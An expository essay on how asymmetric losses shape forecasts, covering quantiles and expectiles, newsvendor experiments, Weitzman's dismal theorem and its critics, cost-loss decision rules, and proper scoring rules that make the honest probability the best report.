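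Statisticians later used the same loss to estimate quantiles from data. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, minimizes the sum of lin-lin losses instead. With a = 9 and b = 1, a hydrologist could use it to estimate the 90th percentile of the crest from rainfall without modelling the rest of the distribution.

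### What people actually order

In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) tested whether people find the right quantile when they know the distribution. They told 34 MBA students at Duke University that demand for a product was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. The product sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency, and unsold units were worthless. In 15 rounds each unit cost 3 francs, so the best order was the 75th percentile of demand, 225. In the other 15 rounds each unit cost 9 francs, so the best order was the 25th percentile, 75. Before choosing, the students could look up the whole distribution of profits for any order.

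They ordered an average of 177 units of the high-profit product and 134 units of the low-profit one. Both averages were on the correct side of the mean demand of 150, but much too close to it. Schweitzer and Cachon calculated that such orders reduce expected profit by 5% for the high-profit product and 61% for the low-profit one. Both orders missed the optimum by similar amounts, but the low-profit product had only a ninth as much profit to lose. Average orders barely changed over the rounds.

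Most of the obvious explanations fail because they predict errors in the same direction for both products. People who dislike risk or waste would order too little of both, and people who hate running out would order too much of both. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses, can predict both errors, but only if losses are possible. So Schweitzer and Cachon ran a second experiment with 44 students. Some of them faced demand between 901 and 1,200 and couldn't lose money whatever they ordered. With that demand, the students ordered 1,093 on average when the best order was 1,125, and 1,022 when it was 975. All 44 had taken a course that taught the newsvendor solution.

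*Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a preregistered 2021 replication of the first experiment, with 40 students at each of two universities. The table gives average orders for demand between 1 and 300.

| Group | High-profit product | Low-profit product |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal order | 225 | 75 |
| Duke, first experiment | 176.7 | 134.1 |
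| Duke, second experiment | 186.9 | 142.2 |
| Cornell, 2021 | 196.3 | 131.3 |
| Texas at Dallas, 2021 | 177.5 | 134.5 |

This pattern, now called the pull to center, seems very well established for averages. Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, found it stable across 24 papers, although which product has the larger error depends on the experiment's design. Professional purchasing managers show it too. It is less clear how well the pattern describes individuals, and Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014), in *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered*, complained that researchers had tested it only on group averages. Schweitzer and Cachon's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that it describes individuals well. With demand between 1 and 300, the median student moved two-thirds of the way from mean demand to the best order for the high-profit product, and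 not at all for the low-profit one. The corresponding averages were 49% and 10%.

Schweitzer and Cachon were left with two explanations. People may start from mean demand and adjust too little, or they may dislike any mismatch between the order and demand, whatever it costs. The second explanation adds a symmetric loss to the asymmetric one. If each unit of mismatch in either direction adds a penalty d, the best order moves to the quantile at (a + d)/(a + b + 2d), which is closer to the median. But d would have to be about 11 francs to produce the average high-profit order in the first experiment and about 22 francs to produce the low-profit one, so a single linear penalty doesn't fit both.

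The cause of the pull-to-center effect probably isn't specific to inventories. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022), in *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors*, found the equivalent pattern in a price-gouging game with the same mathematics. The effect also isn't necessarily permanent. It survived 100 rounds of practice in an earlier study, but it shrank substantially or disappeared in *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, where subjects saw new outcomes every few seconds. Repeated feedback on the same order seemed to help more than the chance to try many different orders.

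These results show the risk in inferring people's losses from the numbers they choose. An order of 177 out of 300 is at the 59th percentile, which would be optimal if a lost sale cost 1.4 times as much as an unsold unit, but the true ratio was 3. An observer who assumed that the students were optimizing would have concluded that they cared much less about lost sales than they had reason to. Estimating a forecaster's losses from past forecasts carries the same risk.

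### Other losses with the same best forecast

A quantile is also the best forecast under some losses other than lin-lin. Suppose the town's damage depends on proportional errors, so that forecasting 50 cm when the river reaches 100 is as bad as forecasting 100 when it reaches 200. The hydrologist can apply lin-lin loss to the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. With a = 9 and b = 1, the best forecast is still the 90th percentile.

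The same holds for any increasing transformation g. An underprediction then costs a[g(y) − g(x)] and an overprediction costs b[g(x) − g(y)], where x is the forecast and y the outcome. A small rise in the forecast changes g(x) by the same amount whether the river ends up above or below the forecast. That amount multiplies both the saving and the cost, so it cancels, and the condition for the optimal forecast is again F(x) = a/(a + b). Gneiting calls these losses generalized piecewise linear. Under mild conditions, they are the only losses for which a given quantile is always an optimal forecast, a result he credits to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000).

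The class also includes step functions, which help show who can share a forecast. Suppose a town closes a riverside road whenever the forecast is above 120 cm. It loses 9 if the road is open and the river rises above 120 cm, and 1 if it closes the road unnecessarily. Other towns have roads at other heights. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (Yen and Yen, 2018) uses a theorem of Ehm and colleagues which implies that every loss in the class is a weighted sum of threshold losses like these, all with the same cost ratio. A forecast of the 90th percentile therefore suits every town with a ratio of 9 to 1, whatever the height of its road, but not a town with a ratio of 2 to 1.

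Quantiles also carry over when one quantity is converted to another that always increases with it. If flood damage always increases with crest height, the damage at the 90th percentile of height is the 90th percentile of damage. Means don't generally have this property. In the hydrologist's example, the square of the mean height is 10,000, while the mean of the squared height is 10,400.

### Expectiles

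Sometimes the loss per centimetre grows with the size of the error, but without the exponential growth of LINEX. Quad-quad loss is a times the squared error for an underprediction and b times the squared error for an overprediction. The optimal point forecast under this loss is an expectile, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. It satisfies

a × E[amount by which the forecast is too low] = b × E[amount by which the forecast is too high],

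where each amount is zero when the error goes the other way. If a = b, the expected amounts are equal and the forecast is the mean. An expectile is therefore an asymmetric counterpart of the mean, just as a quantile is an asymmetric counterpart of the median.

With a = 9 and b = 1, the hydrologist's expectile is 117.2 cm, well below the 90th percentile of 125.6 cm. At 117.2 cm, the forecast is too low by an average of 2.15 cm and too high by an average of 19.4 cm, counting errors in the other direction as zero, which gives the required ratio of 1 to 9. At 125.6 cm the ratio would be 1 to 28. The river would exceed the expectile about 19% of the time. Unlike for a quantile, this percentage depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the cost ratio.

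Like the mean, an expectile depends on how far away the extreme outcomes are. The next table shows the mechanic's best forecasts when the long job takes ten days and when it takes thirty.

| Loss | Forecast if the long job takes 10 days | Forecast if it takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error (median) | 2 days | 2 days |
| Lin-lin, 3 to 1 (75th percentile) | 3 days | 3 days |
| Squared error (mean) | 3.4 days | 7.4 days |
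| Quad-quad, 3 to 1 (expectile) | 5.3 days | 13.9 days |

If the 3-to-1 ratio is right, a customer who pays a fixed daily rate for a rental car should prefer the quantile. The expectile would suit someone for whom each further day of delay is worse than the last. Knowing that underprediction is "three times as costly" isn't enough to choose between three days and 5.3 days, because the choice also depends on how the cost grows with the size of the error.

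## What happens when the loss from underprediction is extreme or unbounded?

Loss ratios of 3 to 1 or 9 to 1 move the best forecast a moderate distance from the middle of the distribution. If the loss from underprediction is a million times the loss from overprediction, readers can learn almost nothing from the best forecast about what the forecaster expects. If the loss grows fast enough as underprediction increases, there is no best forecast.

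### The edge of the distribution

Under lin-lin loss, the best forecast is the quantile at a/(a + b), so it moves towards the top of the distribution as a/b grows. The next table shows this for the hydrologist's normal distribution, with a mean of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm, and for two distributions with heavier tails. One is a bell-shaped Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to match the normal distribution's mean and standard deviation. The other is a Pareto distribution with a mean of 3, in which the probability of exceeding any value x above 1 is x^(−1.5).

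| Cost ratio a/b | Percentile | Normal | Student-t | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 100 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 90th | 126 | 122 | 4.6 |
| 99 | 99th | 147 | 153 | 21.5 |
| 999 | 99.9th | 162 | 201 | 100 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999th | 195 | 688 | 10,000 |

At a ratio of 9, the normal and Student-t forecasts differ by only 4 cm. At 999,999 they differ by almost 5 metres, although the two distributions have the same mean and standard deviation. Nearly all of that difference comes from the shape of the far tail, and no one could tell from a river record which distribution is right. If the normal distribution is correct, the river will crest above 195 cm on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. The last Pareto forecast is more than 3,000 times the mean.

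If the quantity has a maximum, a high enough ratio makes that maximum the best forecast. At a ratio of 1,000, the mechanic who gives a ten-day repair a 20% chance and another who gives it a 1% chance should both promise ten days, so a customer can't tell from the promise which probability a mechanic assigned. If overprediction carries no loss, the forecast should be as high as possible, but the three distributions in the table have no maximum.

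### When no forecast is best

LINEX loss can fail more completely, by giving every finite forecast the same infinite expected loss. Its expected value includes the term exp(−ax)E[exp(aY)], where x is the forecast and Y the outcome. If Y has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal, E[exp(aY)] is infinite for every positive a. With a = 0.05, raising the forecast by a metre divides the term by about 148, but it remains infinite. The hydrologist therefore can't use expected loss to choose between forecasts.

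Some lighter tails cause the same problem once a is large enough. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 cm, the LINEX forecast is about 40 cm when a = 0.04 and 80 cm when a = 0.049, but it doesn't exist when a = 0.05.

Absolute percentage error, which favored forecasts near zero in Gneiting's simulation, can also grow without limit, but when the outcome is close to zero. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under this error is the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome. For the mechanic, this lowers the best forecast from two days to one. The simulated asset's value is so often close to zero that the reweighted probabilities have an infinite total, so the median is undefined.

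The expected percentage error is then infinite for every positive forecast, and the simulated averages were finite only because the simulation had a finite number of days. In any finite run, the average error is roughly proportional to the forecast unless the forecast is tiny, so the optimist's average error was about 100 times the pessimist's.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found an infinite expectation of the same kind. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra unit, with certainty, about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then. In the standard model, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to someone whose consumption is C, where today's consumption is 1 and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra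 unit is worth 10,000 times as much to people living on 1% of today's consumption as it is to people today.

Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. The value of the extra unit is then exp(−ηY), and its expected value has the same form as the expectation in the LINEX formula, with disastrously low consumption in place of an extremely high river. If Y is normal with a known variance, the expectation is finite. But nobody knows the variance, and Weitzman supposes that people must infer it from a limited number of past observations. Averaging over the possible variances turns the normal distribution into a Student-t. As Y falls toward minus infinity, the tail probabilities shrink only as a power of |Y|, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, so the expectation is infinite.

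To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption that depends on a parameter λ, which represents how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 times annual consumption, and 0.1% if λ is 1,000 times. The dismal theorem is that the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, however many observations people have. For any fixed λ, enough data would bring the answer to its true value. Weitzman worries that λ is very large and poorly known, while data on planetary disasters are scarce.

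He illustrated the danger with a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain", but the theorem doesn't depend on them. It applies to any disaster without a known limit.

### The dispute

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected first to the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is too expensive.

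Nordhaus also argued that the tails might not be heavy enough to make the expectation infinite. In a simplified version of the model, that happens only if risk aversion is high relative to the rate at which the probability of a disaster falls with its size. He estimated that rate from ten-year declines in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates of the Pareto exponent were between about 2.3 and 4.5, and he concluded that with an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4. (If the exponent describes the cumulative probability, as it usually does, the threshold is 3.) Both thresholds are above Weitzman's value of 2. But for declines of more than 70%, the estimated exponent was 2.36, give or take 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia, so this is weak evidence about a collapse of the whole world economy.

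Another objection is that the theorem does not include policies. Under the theorem, the first unit sent to the future may be infinitely valuable, but once some units have arrived, nobody there can be left with nothing. Horowitz and Lange (2014) showed in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that the best amount to spend on protection is still finite where Weitzman's calculation applies.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that this requires a transfer certain to arrive, whereas cutting emissions only changes the odds. Suppose the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−g), and consumption falls as T^(−γ). Expected welfare is then finite only if

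g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

η has to be below 1.5 if γ = 2, as in Nordhaus's climate model, and g = 2, as in a simple model of climate feedbacks. If no affordable policy makes the tail thin enough, every policy has an infinitely bad expected result, just as every LINEX forecast had an infinite expected loss.

Nordhaus also argued that 400,000 years of ice-core data limit the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C, which would remove the heavy tail. Millner answered that damage could still be unlimited even if temperature is not. Standard damage functions leave some consumption at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption instead falls to zero at a temperature the planet might reach, the expectation is infinite again.

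In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) argued that economists can easily remove an infinite result by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but that the finite answer is then very sensitive to how they do it. This sensitivity concerned him more than the infinity itself. He added that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his own climate modelling.

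*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) tested for heavy tails in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne. Results from two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem. Results from the third supported it at low discount rates under most estimation methods, and previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. Such tests can show whether a model has heavy tails, but a model can have thin tails because its builders left out the worst outcomes.

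### Which assumption carries the result?

Weitzman's theorem requires both a heavy tail and a utility function under which the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The utility function matters more, because if the value of an extra unit has a finite maximum, its expected value is finite under any distribution. Millner points out that when η is at least 1, any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected utility itself negative infinity, even without a heavy tail.

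The heavy tail can also be disputed, because it comes from Weitzman's choice of a prior, the distribution that describes beliefs about the unknown variability before any data arrive. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another common way of representing ignorance, leads to a thin tail.

Millner proposes a smooth utility function in which the value of an extra unit of consumption stays finite even at zero consumption. One parameter controls how large that value can get. In his heavy-tailed example, raising the parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, while raising it further changes the price comparatively little. Millner takes this as an answer to Weitzman because reasonable parameter values give moderate results, but it works only for someone who has a reason to choose a value above 1. Bounded individual utilities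 also don't settle how bad a catastrophe is for a society, because Millner shows that their sum can still be unbounded if a few people are extremely averse to risk.

### Limits on the loss, the range or the percentile

A forecaster has the same options when LINEX loss has no optimum. Suppose the river's crest has a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 cm and a mean of 113 cm (the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5), and the LINEX loss has a = 0.05 and b = 1. With these values, overpredicting by a metre gives a loss of about 4.

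| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| LINEX loss, no limits | None exists |
| LINEX loss capped at 1,000 | 277 cm |
| LINEX loss capped at 1,000,000 | 658 cm |
| LINEX loss, crests above 5 m ruled out | 335 cm |
| LINEX loss, crests above 10 m ruled out | 710 cm |
| 99th percentile | 320 cm |
| 99.9th percentile | 469 cm |

A cap on the loss assumes that beyond some point things can't get worse. This is often true for a small town, where an eight-metre flood and a ten-metre flood might both destroy everything. The hydrologist can then set the cap from the value of the town. Putting a number on the loss of a civilization is much harder. The table supports Weitzman's warning that this number matters, because raising the cap from a thousand to a million more than doubles the forecast.

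Limiting the range assumes that the river cannot crest any higher, so the limit should come from physical evidence, such as the height of the valley walls. A limit chosen for convenience can determine the forecast. For example, raising the limit from 5 to 10 metres adds 375 cm to it, although the river has only about a 0.06% chance of cresting above 5 metres.

The 99th percentile barely depends on either limit. Ruling out crests above 5 metres lowers it from 320 to 316 cm. A percentile exists for every distribution, even one with an infinite mean, and readers can interpret it if they know its level. But choosing the 99th percentile under lin-lin loss implies that each centimetre of underprediction is penalized 99 times as heavily as a centimetre of overprediction, and the percentile doesn't show how bad the remaining 1% of outcomes might be. A forecaster could also report the average of those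 outcomes, which financial risk managers call conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting shows that no scoring function is strictly consistent for that average on its own, so it is harder to grade than a percentile.

Nordhaus suggests a way to find out whether the ignored outcomes matter. Planners might base a building code on the "100-year earthquake", the size with a 1% chance each year, and require houses to stand 100 metres from a fault. They can then repeat the analysis for rarer earthquakes, such as those with annual chances of 0.1% and 0.01%. If the required distance stays near 100 metres, they can stop. If it rises to 200, then 400, then 1,000 metres, the policy depends on where they set the cutoff.

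Forecasters can give readers much of the same information by publishing several percentiles. For the normal distribution in the first table, the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles are 126, 147 and 162 cm, and the gaps between them shrink. For the Pareto distribution they are 4.6, 21.5 and 100, so the value more than quadruples each time the probability of exceeding it falls tenfold. With daily outcomes, readers can check the 90th percentile within a few months, but outcomes should exceed the 99.9th only about once in three years.

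## How does a user turn a probability into a decision?

A forecaster who publishes a whole distribution leaves each user to decide how to act on it. The cost-loss model is the standard account of that decision for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a flood. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by Anders Ångström. Glahn (2004) counts two papers from the 1950s as landmarks in the field, one by Jack Thompson and one by Thompson and Glenn Brier.

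### Protect if the probability exceeds C/L

A user can pay a cost C for protection. If the user doesn't pay and the event happens, the user loses L.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Don't protect | L | 0 |

Protecting costs C whatever happens. If the event has probability p, the expected expense of not protecting is pL. Protecting is therefore cheaper when C < pL, which is the same as

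p > C/L.

C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, takes this rule from Thompson and Brier's 1955 paper. When p equals C/L, the user can choose either course.

Suppose the hydrologist gives the river a 5% chance of flooding the waterfront tomorrow. Three businesses there would each lose $10,000 in a flood if they took no precautions. The bookshop can carry its stock upstairs for $100, the café can put up barriers for $500, and the boatyard would have to hire a crane for $3,000.

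| Business | C/L | Expense if protected | Expected expense if unprotected | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | 0.01 | $100 | $500 | Protect |
| Café | 0.05 | $500 | $500 | Either |
| Boatyard | 0.30 | $3,000 | $500 | Don't protect |

Suppose the hydrologist still believes 5% but reports 32% to be on the safe side. The boatyard's owner, whose threshold is 30%, now hires the crane for $3,000. The expected cost of doing nothing was $500, so the cautious figure has cost the boatyard $2,500 in expectation. It hasn't helped the other two owners either, because the bookshop's owner would have protected anyway and the café's owner was indifferent.

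### One probability, many thresholds

However many users there are, reporting 32% instead of 5% changes the decision of everyone with a ratio between 0.05 and 0.32, and they all pay more for protection than it is worth. Other users' decisions stay the same, because those with lower ratios were already buying protection and 32% is still too low for those with higher ratios. Reporting too low a figure, such as 2%, also does harm, because users with ratios between 0.02 and 0.05 would go without protection they should have bought.

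Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) state in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the true probability gives the lowest expected expense at every cost-loss ratio. Users' ratios already account for the stakes, so a forecaster who raises the probability because of the stakes counts them twice.

An adjusted figure can help people who don't apply their own cost-loss ratios, but one figure can't suit everyone when their ratios call for different decisions. Suppose everyone on the waterfront protects whenever the reported chance is above 50%, and the real chance is 5%. The hydrologist could save the bookshop by reporting 51%, but then the boatyard would hire its crane, which isn't worth the cost at 5%. Yes-or-no forecasts have the same problem. Carter pointed out that because a whole community has to use them, they rest on a sort of average cost-loss ratio, which he took to be 0.5.

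Carter also calculated the cost of playing safe with such forecasts. He used five-hour forecasts of cloud ceiling and visibility at Seattle from September 1965 to March 1966, and a table of take-off and landing expenses that an aeronautics professor had drawn up with aircraft operators. The results are percentages of the protectable losses.

| Strategy | Ceiling | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize expected expense, using the probabilities | 10.3 | 7.7 |
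| Prepare for the most likely category of weather | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Prepare for one category worse than that | 13.2 | 11.7 |

The expenses were rough averages over many kinds of operation, so the ranking is more informative than the exact differences between strategies. Preparing for worse weather than the forecast was the most expensive strategy in both cases.

Users can sometimes undo a forecaster's caution. If floods follow only 5% of the hydrologist's 32% forecasts, a user who has the record can treat 32% as 5%. Richardson recommends that forecasters make such corrections themselves, so that users can take the published probabilities at face value. Whoever makes the correction needs a long record, and the forecaster's adjustment for caution must stay the same.

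### What a forecast is worth

The model also provides a measure of what Murphy called value, the benefit to people who use a forecast. Relative economic value compares three average expenses:

V = (E_climate − E_forecast)/(E_climate − E_perfect).

E_climate is the expense of a user who knows only how often the event happens, and who therefore always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. If the event happens on a share o of occasions, E_climate is the smaller of C and oL. E_perfect, which equals oC, is the expense of a user who protects only when the event is going to happen. A value of 1 means the forecast is as useful as a perfect one, and 0 means it is no more useful than knowing the frequency. If the value is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

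Suppose the waterfront floods on 5% of days. The hydrologist gives a 62% chance of flooding on one day in twenty and a 2% chance on the others, and floods occur at those rates.

| Business | Daily expense, frequency only | Using the forecast | Perfect forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | $100 | $100 | $5 | 0 |
| Café | $500 | $215 | $25 | 0.60 |
| Boatyard | $500 | $340 | $150 | 0.46 |

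The bookshop gains nothing because even 2% is above its threshold, so it protects every day. If the hydrologist published only "flood" on the 62% days and "no flood" on the rest, a bookseller who followed the forecast would spend $195 a day, almost twice the cost of always protecting. The café gains the most. Richardson shows that a yes-or-no forecast is most valuable to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the event's frequency.

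Richardson's example uses forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in a day in the Northern Hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. A single run of the European weather centre's model had about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast for users with ratios near 0.3, and none for those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions, had more value for every user and helped users across a much wider range of ratios.

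A single score for forecast quality can hide these differences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The corresponding skill score measures the improvement over always forecasting the usual frequency. Murphy showed in 1966 that this skill score equals the overall value to a population whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real ratios seem to be much lower. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. For rain of more than 20 mm in a day, the ensemble's Brier skill score was 0.06, but the users who gained most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

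Testing at only one threshold can also hide errors. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that sends possibly faulty answers for human review, based on reports from two models with independent evidence. Averaging the reports is the wrong way to combine them here, but it leads to the same decisions as the right way when a review costs half the loss it prevents. When a review costs a fifth of the loss, averaging raises the avoidable expense by about 10%.

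### Recent evaluations

Researchers now use relative economic value to test AI weather models. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) turned Aardvark, a model that produces single forecasts, into an ensemble. They tested it on unusually high and low values of six weather variables. Ten days ahead, the maximum relative economic value was 0.07 for the single forecast and 0.32 for the ensemble.

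Users with very low ratios are harder to help. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the models had difficulty providing value for precipitation and wind speed when the ratio was below 0.01. Like the bookshop, such users benefit only if the forecaster can identify occasions when the chance is well under 1%. The usual ensemble probability is the share of runs in which the event happens, so ten runs can't produce any figure between 0 and 10%. Richardson found that for an event with a 1% frequency, ensembles of several hundred runs could be worthwhile if most users had low ratios. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) reports that its basic model for forecasting geomagnetic disturbances had less value, and for a narrower range of users, as the events became more extreme.

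Evaluations differ in the threshold they assume. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on extreme rainfall, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) try many probability thresholds for each cost-loss ratio (C/L) and report the highest value. The road-icing paper states that this is a maximum potential value, and that a user who chose a threshold in advance might not achieve it. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) instead recalibrates its frost probabilities and assumes that each user protects when the probability is at least C/L, a rule it takes from a 2025 paper by Perez-Lebel and colleagues.

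The choice matters if the forecaster is cautious. Suppose the hydrologist reported every 2% as 10%. The café's owner would put up the barriers every day, and the forecast's value to the café would fall from 0.60 to 0. The potential value, which is the maximum over all thresholds, would remain 0.60 because a threshold of 50% would still separate the two kinds of day. A high potential value is therefore no evidence that users can safely act on the probabilities as reported.

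### Choosing how much protection to buy

Many users choose how much protection to buy. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, start from the yes-or-no model of Thompson and of Katz and Murphy. In their version, C is the cost of each unit of protection and L is the loss from each unit of shortfall. Each centimetre of flood barrier above the water level wastes C, while each centimetre of shortfall loses L but saves C, a net cost of L − C. This is lin-lin loss, so the best height is the 1 − C/L quantile of the forecast water level.

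The hydrologist's usual distribution for the crest is normal, with a mean of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm. Users with ratios of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30 therefore need barriers of 147, 133 and 110 cm, which are the 99th, 95th and 70th percentiles. If the hydrologist published only the 95th percentile and everyone built to it, the first user's barrier would be 14 cm too low. The third user's would be 22 cm too high, and that user's expected loss from imperfect protection would be 48% larger than necessary.

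### Changing the threshold

Protection often prevents only part of the loss. Richardson shows that the threshold is then the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If the café's barriers would prevent only half of the $10,000 loss, its threshold rises from 5% to 10%.

Minimizing average expense also assumes that users don't mind risk. Richardson relaxes this assumption by replacing money with utility, which measures how good each outcome is for the user. If spending nothing has utility 1 and losing L has utility 0, the threshold is 1 minus the utility of paying C. If utility depends on the logarithm of wealth, losing half of one's wealth is equally bad for rich and poor. The threshold then falls from 30% to 13% if the boatyard's owner has $11,000, but only to 29% if the owner has $100,000. An owner with either amount can use the same 5% forecast, because the threshold allows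 for aversion to risk.

Carter describes another strategy for users with little capital, who want to avoid a run of losses. These users allow for uncertainty in the forecast probability and protect more often. In the Seattle ceiling forecasts, this raised average expenses from 10.3% to 11.2% of protectable losses, an increase that a user close to bankruptcy might gladly accept.

Irreversible losses affect later decisions too. A grower who loses a fruit crop to frost tonight has nothing to protect for the rest of the season. Quiroga and Cerda (2009) study a dynamic cost-loss model for such problems. In a simple version, let K be the expected expense over the rest of the season if the crop survives tonight. The expected total is C + K if the grower protects tonight and pL + (1 − p)K if not, so the threshold for protecting is C/(L − K). With C = $500, L = $10,000 and K = $2,000, the threshold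 is 6.25%, compared with 5% under C/L.

Irreversibility raises the threshold here because losing the crop also ends the need to protect it. If the frost could kill the trees, L should include future harvests, and the threshold might be far lower. In *Wait and see*, Tan (2026) considers an owner who receives benefits until either a failure or a preventive action ends the process. The best policy is still to act once the probability of failure passes a threshold, but acting gives up the benefits of waiting, so the owner has to count those as well as C and L.

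### Shared decisions and events that happen once

People who share a floodgate can't each use their own threshold. Suppose one gate would protect all three businesses, and closing it would cost each of them as much as protecting itself separately. The total cost is $3,600 and the total loss is $30,000, a ratio of 0.12. If a dollar counts equally whoever loses it, that ratio is the shared threshold, so the gate should stay open when the chance of a flood is 5%, although the bookseller would want it closed. The owners can disagree about whose losses matter most while agreeing on the probability.

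Some people ignore public warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith assume that the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the agency issues a warning, so an agency that warns at 60% gets 60% compliance. A higher threshold increases compliance but leaves more events without a warning. When protection is cheap, the best threshold in their model is about 58%, far above the cost-loss ratio. The UK's severe weather service used 60% for its early warnings, and Roulston and Smith suggest imperfect compliance as a possible justification. The close match is weak support, because the 58% figure depends on an assumed compliance rate and on treating all forecast probabilities as equally common. Even if 60% is the right threshold for a warning, the agency can still publish a 5% or 30% chance for people who want to act earlier.

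Thompson and Brier's rule minimizes expense over a long run of similar decisions. There is no such run for an event that can happen at most once, such as the collapse of a particular dam, so the rule then depends on the user's willingness to compare options by expected utility. This seems reasonable for bearable losses, since people face many unrelated risks over a lifetime, which partly average out. It is more controversial for a loss that nobody could recover from. A user can treat such a loss as very large, but as L grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

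One-off events also make the forecaster harder to check. Nobody can calculate relative economic value from a single outcome, or tell from it that the forecaster reported 32% but believed 5%. The forecaster's record on other events may help, but only if they were equally cautious about those.

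## Should high stakes change the probability itself?

When the hydrologist believed 5% and reported 32%, the boatyard hired a crane it didn't need. The motive for exaggerating may still seem sound, because if missing a flood is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the number should perhaps lean towards the less harmful error. Whether it should depends on how the stakes enter the forecaster's score. Stakes of any size can enter a score without making 32% a better report than 5%, but one natural way of including them makes 32% the best report. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone can arrive at a credence without judging the stakes. The results below take the credence as given.)

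### Why the credence is the best report

Let p be the forecaster's credence and x the report. Under squared error, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when x = p.

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for reporting x is −log x if the event happens and −log(1 − x) if it doesn't. With credence p, the slope of the expected penalty is (x − p)/[x(1 − x)]. This is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above p, so the minimum is again at x = p.

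A score with this property is proper, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper, including absolute error, which made "no flood" the best report at a credence of 30%. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives another example, in which a ball is drawn at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of one-third has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who absurdly gives each colour a probability of zero has a total of only 1.

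Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant doesn't change the best report. If the hydrologist with a credence of 5% pays a million dollars per unit of squared error, the expected payment is $47,500 for reporting 5% and about $120,000 for reporting 32%. At a billion dollars per unit, both figures are a thousand times larger, so exaggerating costs more and 5% is still the best report.

Adding a loss that depends only on the outcome makes no difference either. If a flood would destroy $10 million of property whatever the forecast, that adds $500,000 to the expected loss from every report.

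### A score made of decisions

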